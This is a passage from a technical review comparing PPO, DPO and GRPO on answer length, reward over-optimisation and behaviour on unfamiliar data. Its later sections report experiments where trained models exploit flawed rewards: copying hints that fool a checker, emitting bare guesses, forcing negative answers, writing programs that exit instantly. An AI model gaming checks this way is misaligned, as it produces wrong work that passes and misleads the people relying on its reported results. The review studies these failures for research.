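Balancing the Stack pairs by length and retraining the reward model reversed the effect. PPO's answers then averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and beat those from standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. But balancing did not always work. On WebGPT, it left the reward model with an accuracy of 52.6%, barely above chance, so the original model had probably learned little besides length. On RLCD, it hardly changed the correlation with length.

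A reward model for harmlessness gave slightly higher scores to shorter answers, with a correlation of about −0.3, and training with PPO on that reward model did not lengthen answers. The correlation makes sense because a brief refusal is often harmless. PPO's effect on length therefore depends mainly on which answers the reward model scores highly.

### DPO: a reward that adds up over tokens

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and on summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 versus 75.7 tokens on HH-RLHF and 37.9 versus 35.2 for the summaries. Yet the trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller $\beta$ made them longer still.

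DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so the researchers examined its implicit reward. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the training answers, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers the policy had generated.

The difference arises partly because the implicit reward is $\beta$ times a sum of log-ratios, one for each token. When the policy generates the answer, the expected value of each log-ratio is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the total tends to grow with length. If the average log-ratio is 0.05 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a 100-token answer has an implicit reward of 0.5 and a 200-token answer has 1.0, even if the two are equally good. The policy did not generate the training answers, so it may give many of their tokens a lower probability than the reference model does. Those tokens have negative log-ratios, so the total need not grow with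 length.

This arithmetic also means that any policy that has moved away from its reference model could show some such correlation on its own answers, so the 30–46% figure is not clear evidence of length exploitation. The doubling in length is stronger evidence, because the training pairs contained so little preference for long answers.

To control length, Park and colleagues subtracted a cost of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the KL-penalised objective and repeated DPO's derivation. The resulting loss is

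$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)\Big].$$

A longer chosen answer makes the total inside the function larger because the extra term accounts for the part of the preference that comes from length. This leaves less for the policy to learn. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the factor that weights the pair's gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.27 at the start of training. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the factor rises to 0.73.

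The new loss kept answers much closer to their original length. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose slightly on HH-RLHF and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. That is a good result for shorter answers, because GPT-4 tends to favour long ones. A large $\beta$ also limits length, but it lowers win rates more. At the same average length, models trained with the new loss and a smaller $\beta$ had win rates close to 20% better on HH-RLHF and 15% better on summaries than ordinary DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.5. They had also moved further from the reference model, so moving away from it does not inevitably make answers longer.

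In one HH-RLHF run, ordinary DPO nearly doubled answer length within the first tenth of a pass over the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. With the length term, the win rate improved steadily over two passes and ended higher, with answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues think ordinary DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which GPT-4 rewards, and fails to learn subtler preferences.

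In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute DPO's length bias to its comparison of two sums of per-token log-ratios with different numbers of terms. Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and every token in both has a log-ratio of 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.1 × (6 − 2) = 0.4, only because the chosen answer is longer. If the lengths were swapped, the margin would be −0.4.

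Lu and colleagues argue that long chosen answers therefore contribute too much to training. The effect is less certain than that, because DPO reduces the weight of a pair as its margin grows. Training raises the probability of more tokens in a longer chosen answer, but raises each one less. The effect of length also reverses if both answers have become less likely, as often happens in DPO. Still, their remedy, which compares equal numbers of randomly chosen tokens from each answer, reduced verbosity and improved results by 5% to 12% over DPO.

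DPO scores an answer by summing log-ratios over its tokens, so the score can depend on the answer's length. Some researchers consider this problem unique to DPO, since PPO's reward model gives a whole answer a single score. PPO does use the same sum, but as a penalty, so extra tokens tend to lower the reward somewhat.

### GRPO: dividing by the length of the answer

The original GRPO loss gives every answer in a group the same total weight and spreads it evenly over the answer's tokens. If two wrong answers have 100 and 400 tokens and each has an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −1/100 in the short answer and −1/400 in the long one. Training therefore pushes down the long answer's log-probability only a quarter as hard. Over many updates, long wrong answers become more common relative to short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

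*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the division by length may have caused some of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers, which became steadily longer during training. Many people had taken that growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason. The paper's corrected version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, divides every answer by the same constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. With a constant of 1,000, every token in both wrong answers would have a weight of −0.001.

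In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and Dr. GRPO on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under both algorithms, answers grew longer as the reward rose. When progress slowed, GRPO's answers kept growing, while Dr. GRPO kept length under control. On five benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter than the GRPO model's, and its accuracy did not suffer. A comparison using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar results.

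Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, which affects how much weight hard questions get, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the length correction alone. The correction also has a drawback. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Dr. GRPO's gradients are noisier.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also links wrong answers to length. It compared two versions of a simpler method based on repeated fine-tuning, and the version trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote longer answers than the version trained only on correct ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only wrong ones, and found that Dr. GRPO's correction for length bias did not change the overall pattern of performance. Length bias therefore can't explain why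 the model learned more from one set of answers than the other.

Many PPO implementations also divide the loss by the answer's length, although PPO's original objective does not. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined five open-source implementations and found this division in all of them. The researchers suspect that developers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because blocks of text have a fixed length. PPO with a verifiable reward can therefore have the same bias as GRPO, depending on the implementation.

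Another common version of GRPO divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the group. This gives every token equal weight, but *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that correct or wrong answers then get more weight overall if they contain more tokens in total. If two correct answers have 100 tokens each and two wrong ones have 400 each, 80% of the tokens carry a negative advantage. The paper calls this a bias and favors balancing the total weight of correct and wrong answers, whereas *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats equal token weights as the correct form of the gradient.

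### Why did GRPO make answers shorter in one study?

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found the opposite effect when training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. GRPO's answers were shorter than those of DAPO, a GRPO variant that averages over all tokens in the group and has no KL penalty. The difference was especially clear when GRPO's KL penalty was weak. Some GRPO answers gave a correct result without any reasoning and still earned the reward. Giving more weight to the required format helped prevent this.

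Lian attributes the short answers to GRPO's division by length. That can only be part of the explanation, because the division favours short answers only when they are correct. A group with both kinds of answer shows how the effects can cancel:

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.0100 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0100 |
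| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 |

The weights of the two short answers add up to zero, as do those of the two long ones. The division therefore has no average effect on length if short and long answers are equally likely to be correct and nothing in the text distinguishes a good solution from a failing one. In practice, failing solutions often look different, so the policy can learn to finish quickly when a solution is going well and to keep writing when it is not. This is consistent with the long wrong answers that Dr. GRPO reduced.

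If short and long answers are not equally accurate, the reward also affects length directly. Suppose all the correct answers have 100 tokens and all the wrong ones have 400. Training then favours short answers, with or without the division. It would favour long answers if the lengths were swapped.

The two studies may differ because their tasks reward length differently. The program that scores Countdown answers can give credit for a correct sum without any written reasoning, so a short answer can earn nearly as much reward as a full explanation. Harder mathematics problems often require written steps, so longer answers may earn more, at least early in training. The weak KL penalty mainly gives the policy more freedom to move towards whichever length earns more reward. It doesn't determine by itself whether answers grow or shrink, since answers grew in the Dr. GRPO experiments, which had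 no KL penalty. To test this explanation, researchers would need to track the accuracy of short and long answers during training.

Another of Lian's results also suggests that dividing each answer's loss by its length does not fully explain the change in answer length. DAPO does not use this division, but it also produced noticeably shorter answers with groups of two and no KL penalty. DAPO differs from GRPO in its clipping and sampling as well, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the division.

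*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that dividing by length shortens answers when most are correct and lengthens them when most are wrong, but that the effect is small in GRPO because the contributions of correct and wrong answers usually balance. In a group with seven correct answers and one wrong one, for example, the wrong answer's advantage is seven times as large as each correct one's. The balance can fail in GSPO, the variant that clips whole answers, because clipping can leave mostly correct answers in the update. The model's answers then become steadily shorter.

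*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also argues that length and GRPO's loss are related in a more complicated way than *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* implies, because a longer answer increases both the sum over tokens and the number it is divided by. In a test on problems that the model could not solve, every reward was zero, so only the KL term could change the policy, but the shortest answers still became much shorter. A KL penalty can therefore affect length by itself, and a stronger one will not always preserve long answers.

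### Are longer reasoning answers better?

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models with different ways of controlling length. In many of their tests, accuracy rose with average length and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, their 4-billion-parameter model reached 24.7% accuracy with about 6,600 tokens per answer. Without a length penalty, it used more than 12,000 tokens per answer and reached 19.5%.

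When the researchers sampled many answers to each problem, the most common final answer was correct more often as answers grew longer. But individual answers also became more scattered, so a single sample was less likely to match the most common one. Extra length may therefore help a developer who samples many answers and takes the most common result, but hurt one who uses a single answer. Some of the added reasoning may be useful even when single-answer accuracy drops.

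### Comparisons under the same judgements

There are few direct comparisons of length. For PPO and DPO, Singhal and colleagues provide one on the same preference data:

| Average tokens | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |

PPO's answers were longer than DPO's on every dataset. DPO increased length about half as much as PPO on WebGPT, five-sixths as much on Stack and a quarter as much on RLCD. The length limit probably narrowed the gap on Stack. The ranking may depend on tuning, since Park and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ makes DPO's answers longer.

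Such differences in length could affect win rates in other studies. For example, Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO on HH-RLHF when GPT-4 judged the answers. If PPO's answers were also longer there, some of its lead may reflect GPT-4's bias toward longer answers.

*NGRPO* (2025) compared PPO and GRPO training on reasoning problems. During evaluation, answers from both algorithms became steadily shorter, as did DAPO's. DAPO's answers were longer during training, but DAPO discards groups in which every answer is correct, which leaves harder problems that need more reasoning. Lengths measured during training can therefore differ even if two models would write equally long answers to the same problem.

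Comparisons of answer length across PPO, DPO and GRPO under one reward are harder to find. Results for GRPO with a learned reward model would be especially useful. If the reward model scores long answers higher, GRPO will give them higher advantages, as PPO does. But GRPO also divides each answer's loss by its length, which would weaken the push towards the longest high-scoring answers and soften the penalty on long answers that score badly.

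## Do they exploit a flawed reward differently?

With PPO, DPO and GRPO, a model can keep improving on the training measure while its answers get worse. Under PPO and GRPO, the model learns to write answers that a reward model or checking program scores too highly. DPO has no separate reward to exploit, but its answers can also get worse as the model fits the preference pairs more closely. It is less clear which algorithm is most prone to this, because the experiments below that planted a known flaw in the reward tested GRPO and closely related methods, not PPO or DPO.

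### Proxy reward and true reward

Developers usually cannot measure the quality they want during training, so they use a proxy reward, such as a reward model's score or the result of a few code tests. The true reward is what the proxy stands for, such as a careful reader's judgement or whether the program works. Training tends to raise both at first, and over-optimisation begins when the true reward falls while the proxy still rises.

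Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, as it later did in the experiments by Tang and colleagues. Under reinforcement learning, the gold model's score followed a simple curve:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)}$$

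The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at 1.8 when the distance is 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20. It falls to 0.8 at a distance of 10, and beyond 12 the policy is worse than the starting model. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined where the reward model goes wrong. They collected answers that a policy wrote during reinforcement learning and called an answer unsupported if it contained a token that would not be expected at that point, given the reward model's training data. They then paired each answer with the starting model's answer to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and the gold model scored the same one higher. The two models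 agreed on 75.91% of the pairs with supported answers, about as often as on ordinary test data. They agreed on only 58.10% of the pairs with unsupported answers, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on.

Reinforcement learning therefore seems to lead the policy towards answers that the reward model scores unreliably. The comparison is not controlled, because unsupported answers come mostly from late in training, when the policy has also had more time to adapt to the reward model's mistakes. Dai and colleagues assign the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens when estimating future reward, so that the policy learns to avoid them. In their tests, this prevented over-optimisation better than the alternatives. The method suits PPO, whose critic already makes such estimates, but GRPO would need another way to apply it.

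### How DPO over-optimises without a reward model

DPO's proxy is the margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, and a policy can widen that margin without writing better answers. Rafailov and colleagues studied this in three offline losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Beyond a certain point in training, further increases in KL divergence made the answers worse, most clearly in smaller models.

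Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They trained it on pairs of Reddit summaries labelled by a gold reward model. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, DPO's win rate peaked after 30–40% of the data and then fell, while the KL divergence kept growing. Neither a length penalty nor a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answers prevented the decline. χ-PO, a variant that penalises large departures from the reference model more heavily, did prevent it.

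Their explanation concerns how DPO limits the policy's movement. Let $\Delta$ be the log-probability ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, so that $\beta\Delta$ is the margin. Near the start of training, the DPO loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta] + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2].$$

The second term pushes the two answers apart and the third limits how far apart they move. If the current policy generated the pairs, the third term's gradient points in the same direction as the KL penalty's. If the pairs are old, this is true only while the policy is close to the reference model. In a toy problem with four possible answers, the two gradients soon diverged as $\beta$ shrank, and they could point in opposite directions.

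A small example shows what the old pairs leave unconstrained. Suppose a dataset contains one pair, and compare two policies that training might produce:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 81.8% | 8.2% | 10% | 0.35 |
| Policy 2 | 20% | 2% | 78% | 1.38 |

Both policies make the chosen answer ten times as likely as the rejected one, so their DPO losses are equal. But Policy 2 has moved much further from the reference model and mostly generates answers that nobody has judged. PPO would sample those answers, score them and apply the KL penalty to them.

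Nguyen and colleagues multiply the loss on each pair by an importance weight, which is the product of the two answers' probability ratios to the reference model:

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The pair in the example would have a weight of 0.33 under Policy 1 and 0.02 under Policy 2. A pair that the policy would no longer write therefore has almost no effect on training. The researchers also cap the weights so that a few pairs cannot dominate.

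With a $\beta$ of 0.01, the weighted version did not decline over two passes, and the policy stopped moving at a distance of about 5.5 (a KL divergence of about 30). With a $\beta$ of 0.1, it moved further from the reference model than the other methods did and still had the best win rate, so staying close alone does not explain its success. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the dataset's chosen ones in 74.0% of comparisons, against 71.1% for ordinary DPO.

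Both versions learned from the same answers and labels, so flawed labels cannot explain the decline on their own. The decline is related to continued training on pairs that no longer resemble the policy's own answers. The weights correct for this mismatch, but they also shrink during training until the policy hardly changes, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a form of early stopping. The experiment does not show how much each effect contributes. Stopping ordinary DPO at its peak would be simpler, but finding the peak would require a reliable measure of quality.

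Such measures can rank methods differently. On HH-RLHF, a learned reward model gave DPO with a length penalty a win rate of 83.9% and ordinary DPO 81.8%, while GPT-4 gave them 58.0% and 71.1%. GPT-4 is biased towards long answers and the reward model makes errors of its own, so it is unclear which was closer to human judgement.

### GRPO with a checker that reads two digits

The errors of a reward model are hard to list, but researchers can plant a known error in a checking program. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) did this with a digit puzzle in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing them. For example, "replace 1 with 21 and 2 with 12" turns 122112 into 211212212112. The checker reads only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt also contains a hint that has the right last two digits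 but mistakes elsewhere, so a model that copies the hint passes the check with a wrong answer.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers with a wrong last digit. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty, using two prompts per round and eight answers per prompt.

| On test prompts | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
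| Answers that pass the check | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers among those that pass | 56.2% | 97.8% |

The change took only 320 sampled answers and occurred in all five runs. With a different mixture of demonstrations, correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

GRPO gives a copied hint and a correct solution the same advantage, but it more strongly reinforces whichever the model writes more often. In a group with two correct solutions, three copied hints and three failures, each of the five passing answers has an advantage of 0.77. The copied hints receive a total of 2.32 and the correct solutions 1.55, so copying will be more common in the next group.

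Moya and colleagues show that this feedback depends on the starting point. In a simpler simulation with exact gradients, they varied the initial share of wrong answers among those that passed the check. At 10%, both the reward and correctness rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. The change that makes a correct answer more likely than a failing one may also make copied hints even more likely, though it can have the opposite effect.

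The training record does not reveal which of the accepted answers are actually correct. The checker would return the same rewards whichever ones were correct, so the model's answers and gradients would also be the same. This does not depend on GRPO's formula, so it also applies to PPO with the same checker and to DPO on pairs that the checker labelled.

Outside information about which accepted answers are wrong can solve the problem. The researchers audited accepted answers and added a correction that made the ones known to be wrong less likely. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. However, they had taught the model to copy hints before GRPO began, and every prompt offered a hint. The experiment therefore shows that GRPO can amplify a known exploit very quickly, but it doesn't show that GRPO would have discovered this one.

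### Why some wrong answers spread and others fade

An imperfect checker does not always have this effect. In the workshop paper *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied single-digit multiplication with a 101,706-parameter transformer. The task has 64 problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and 100 possible answers, from "00" to "99". The model is small enough that the researchers could calculate the probability of every answer at every step.

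For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, without changing the checker's total number of errors. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the correct answer 44.1% of the time, and on average across problems, 12.8% of its accepted answers were wrong. The table shows how training changed the share of accepted answers that were wrong, in percentage points.

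| Training | Each wrong answer accepted on one problem | Same wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO with groups of eight | −10.3 | +66.3 |

Adam is a standard optimiser, a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes. The runs labelled Adam used exact gradients instead of sampled answers. With plain gradient descent and a widely shared wrong answer, accuracy fell to zero. At every learning rate where training converged, the wrong answer did better when it was accepted on more problems, so the pattern held when the optimiser changed, though the size of the effect did not stay the same. At the two highest learning rates with Adam, even wrong answers accepted on one problem spread. The ten runs varied widely, so the +2.8 in the table could also be due to chance.

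This happens because all problems share the same parameters. If the checker accepts "97" for every problem, rewarding that answer on one problem makes the model more likely to write it on the others. If the checker accepts "97" only for 7 × 8, training on the other 63 problems makes the answer less likely, because there it earns less than the average reward. To test this, the researchers gave every problem its own copy of the transformer. The number of problems for which the checker accepted the wrong answer then made almost no difference. When the checker accepted one wrong answer for every problem, the separate copies reached 95.9% accuracy and wrote that answer less often than before training.

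The effect of checker errors also depends on what the model wrote before reinforcement learning. In another test, the model initially gave the shared wrong answer about equally often on all problems. That answer became less common even when the checker accepted it on half of them, because training on the other half discouraged it. The number of errors in a checker therefore poorly predicts how much damage they will do. Two repairs removed equally many errors, but the one that removed the error shared by all the problems led to 98.7% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for the other. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points.

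This may explain the collapse in the digit puzzle, where copying the hint worked on every prompt. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest similar explanations for other conflicting results but have not tested them on large language models. The answers in their experiment are only two digits long, and they taught the model the wrong answers in advance. In a real model, a shared mistake is more likely to be a habit, such as ending a program early, than one fixed string of text.

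### When a second reward takes over

Rewards can also fail in combination. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models with one reward for a correct answer and another for an easier property:

- In the brevity test, the second reward went to answers shorter than 200 tokens.
- In the negative-number test, it went to any negative final answer.
- In the speed test, it went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds.
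- In the instant-exit test, it went to programs that ran in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do.

They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO and with MO-GRPO, which standardises each reward separately within a group before adding them. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts. The last three columns give results for training on both rewards.

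| Model and second reward | Before training | GRPO, correctness only | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | 14.0 | 48.1 | 13.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative number | 14.0 | 48.1 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, speed | 17.6 | 32.5 | 9.6 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instant exit | 17.6 | 32.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, brevity | 7.6 | 63.4 | 22.0 | 21.2 | 21.7 |
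| Qwen3-4B, negative number | 7.6 | 63.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, speed | 45.9 | 59.3 | 35.0 | 39.1 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, instant exit | 45.9 | 59.3 | 10.8 | 7.5 | 12.3 |

All three algorithms did far worse with two rewards than GRPO did with correctness alone, and the differences among them are small by comparison. In the brevity test, GRPO's answers shrank to about nine tokens, just enough for a guess in the required format. This exploits length by making answers shorter, and it also exploits the format because the checker accepts a bare final result.

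The rewards explain most of the collapse. If a model solves a hard problem 40% of the time with a long answer, that answer earns 0.4 on average, while a short guess always earns 1 for brevity. Changing how the algorithm scales the advantages does not change which behaviour earns more. The same incentive would apply to PPO, and to DPO if the summed reward decided which answer to mark as chosen, although the study tested neither.

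The algorithms should differ more when the second reward has a small weight. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and all four answers in a group are wrong, two short and two long. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which gives the short answers an advantage of +1, the same as if brevity were the only reward. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the advantage would be 0.05. PPO normalises over a batch that also contains correct answers to other prompts, so it should also keep most of the difference in scale between the two rewards.

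The results for GRPO fit this account. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Qwen3-4B solved 61.6% of problems in the negative-number test, close to the result of training on correctness alone, but only 21.3% in the brevity test. On Qwen3-1.7B, every weight the researchers tried in the negative-number test eventually led to almost entirely negative answers, and a smaller weight only delayed this. The main comparison used equal weights for Dr. GRPO, so it does not show whether removing the division would have helped.

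Counting the second reward only when the answer was correct did help. In the brevity test, Qwen3-4B then solved 58.1% of problems, and its answers were 44% shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone. The algorithm was still GRPO, so correcting the reward helped much more than switching between GRPO variants.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), another study with a planted loophole, found that models learned to exploit it under both RLOO and GRPO. However, the study compared the scores of a method for detecting the exploit, and these cannot be used to rank the two algorithms.

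### How well does a KL penalty protect the model?

A KL penalty limits how far a flawed reward can move a policy, but it does not favour correct answers over wrong ones with the same reward. Answers with equal rewards stay in the same proportion to each other as in the reference model. This holds at the optimum shared by PPO and DPO, and also at GRPO's stationary policy, because GRPO gives these answers the same average advantage. The table illustrates the consequences with the digit puzzle. It shows the shared optimum for two values of $\beta$, calculated as if the puzzle's average starting figures described a single prompt.

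| | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.5% | 39.0% | 30.5% |
| Optimum with β = 1 | 37.8% | 48.3% | 13.9% |
| Optimum with β = 0.1 | 43.9% | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| Measured after GRPO, no penalty | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0.6% |

With a penalty, a fully optimised policy would have been correct more often than the starting model, rather than almost never correct. But most of its accepted answers would still have been wrong, because the penalty preserves the starting model's mix of right and wrong answers among those accepted.

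That mixture is not always worth preserving. In the multiplication experiment, ordinary training suppressed wrong answers that the checker accepted on only one problem. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 removed this benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. A penalty therefore helps when training would otherwise spread a wrong answer, but hurts when training would otherwise remove it. The developer may not know which case applies, because they cannot tell from the checker's rewards which accepted answers are wrong.

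With a learned reward model, it is hard to choose a penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation but weak enough to allow useful learning. Dai and colleagues point out that the penalty restrains all movement away from the starting model, including movement towards good answers that the reward model can score accurately. DPO has a further weakness, since its $\beta$ acts only through the answers in the dataset. For GRPO, the digit puzzle shows that the usual reason for dropping the penalty when a program computes the reward holds only if the program's check is sound.

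KL divergence has also had mixed success as a warning sign. Li, Woo and colleagues trained models on each reward separately and found that the mathematics models trained on the easier property had 2.8 to 23 times the per-token KL divergence of those trained on correctness. But Wang and colleagues found that KL divergence rose similarly whether or not a model was exploiting a loophole. The type of exploit may explain the difference. Replacing the reasoning with a nine-token guess changes almost all of a model's output, while keeping the reasoning and putting a minus sign in front of the result changes very little of it.

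### Do PPO and GRPO find loopholes that DPO would miss?

On-policy training can find a loophole that no one put in the data. The policy only has to write the exploit once by chance for the reward to make it more likely. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B gave a negative final answer 0.7% of the time. At that rate, a group of eight contains at least one negative answer about 5% of the time. If the other seven answers get zero reward, the negative one has an advantage of 2.65, and GRPO reinforces every token in it. After training on both rewards, 99.9% of the model's answers were negative.

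This is the clearest case of discovery among these experiments, since the researchers had not taught the model to give negative answers. In others, training amplified behaviour that was already common. In the instant-exit test, 64% of the programs that Qwen3-1.7B wrote before training finished within 3 milliseconds, and the models in the digit puzzle and the multiplication task had learned the wrong answers from demonstrations.

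Like GRPO, PPO samples from the current policy, so it should also find loopholes in a program that computes the reward. The direct evidence that PPO exploits rewards comes from learned reward models, including the preference for long answers that Singhal and colleagues documented. A program's loophole could spread at a different speed under PPO, because the critic learns to predict the reward, which reduces the advantage of further exploits. However, GRPO's group average has a similar effect once most answers in a group use the exploit.

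Offline DPO can learn an exploit only from the pairs it has. If the starting model wrote the answers and the flawed rule labelled them, very few pairs would contain a negative answer, though the rule would mark it as chosen in some of them. Online DPO would collect more examples as the exploit became common, so it should behave more like GRPO. Testing this would require giving PPO, GRPO and both forms of DPO the same starting model, loophole and number of scored answers.

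The explanation for DPO's own decline is also partly an inference. In the Reddit experiment, the win rate fell as the KL divergence rose, and the dataset's answers became less likely during training. Probability must have moved to answers outside the dataset, as Nguyen and colleagues argue, but those answers may not have caused the whole decline. DPO can also learn a superficial feature of the chosen answers, such as their length, and exaggerate it. Importance weights would reduce that problem too, since they slow training once the policy has moved away from the pairs.

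## What does each do with answers and prompts unlike its training data?

DPO can make a model more likely to give answers that nobody has judged, and in some experiments these answers meant the opposite of the chosen answer. PPO and GRPO are partly protected from this because they sample new answers from the policy during training and score them. There is less evidence about unfamiliar prompts. A DPO-trained policy often ranks answers to new kinds of prompts less accurately than a separate reward model does. But one study found almost no difference between DPO and GRPO models on tasks outside their training.

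### Can DPO reach policies that PPO cannot?

Xu and colleagues prove that every PPO solution also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not PPO solutions. A PPO solution here means a policy that is optimal for some reward model that fits the preference pairs as well as possible. The first result follows from DPO's derivation. The optimal policy's implicit reward differs from the reward model's score only by a term that cancels within each pair, so the policy fits the pairs as well as the reward model does.

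For the second half, they give an example with three possible answers and a single preference pair, which leaves out the third answer.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Unseen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| PPO's policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the policy gives the chosen answer a probability of $a$ and the rejected one $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$. This is lowest when $b$ is zero, however small $a$ is, so a policy that almost always writes the unseen answer can still minimise the loss. PPO's optimum multiplies each reference probability by a positive factor, so the unseen answer, which has a reference probability of zero, still has a probability of zero at that optimum.

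The example depends on that zero probability. A language model gives every answer some positive probability, so PPO can reach much the same policy. Suppose the reference model gives the two answers in the pair 45% each and the unseen answer 10%, and $\beta$ is 1. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1, the rejected answer 0 and the unseen answer 5, PPO's optimum gives the unseen answer 90%. The pair doesn't constrain the unseen answer's score, so this reward model fits the data as well as one that scores it −5. When all probabilities are positive, every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, and the two sets of solutions are the same, which agrees with the theorem by Swamy and colleagues.

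The theorem also covers every policy that minimises the loss, whereas training produces only one. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable score, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. DPO's gradient then raises the chosen answer's score, lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount and leaves the unseen answer's unchanged. If the chosen and rejected answers each start at 45% and the unseen answer at 10%, the unseen answer only becomes less likely. If the rejected answer starts at 80% and the other two at 10% each, the unseen answer rises to 15% and then falls towards zero, while the chosen answer becomes more likely throughout. DPO's loss permits the policy with 90% on the unseen answer, but training would not lead to it here.

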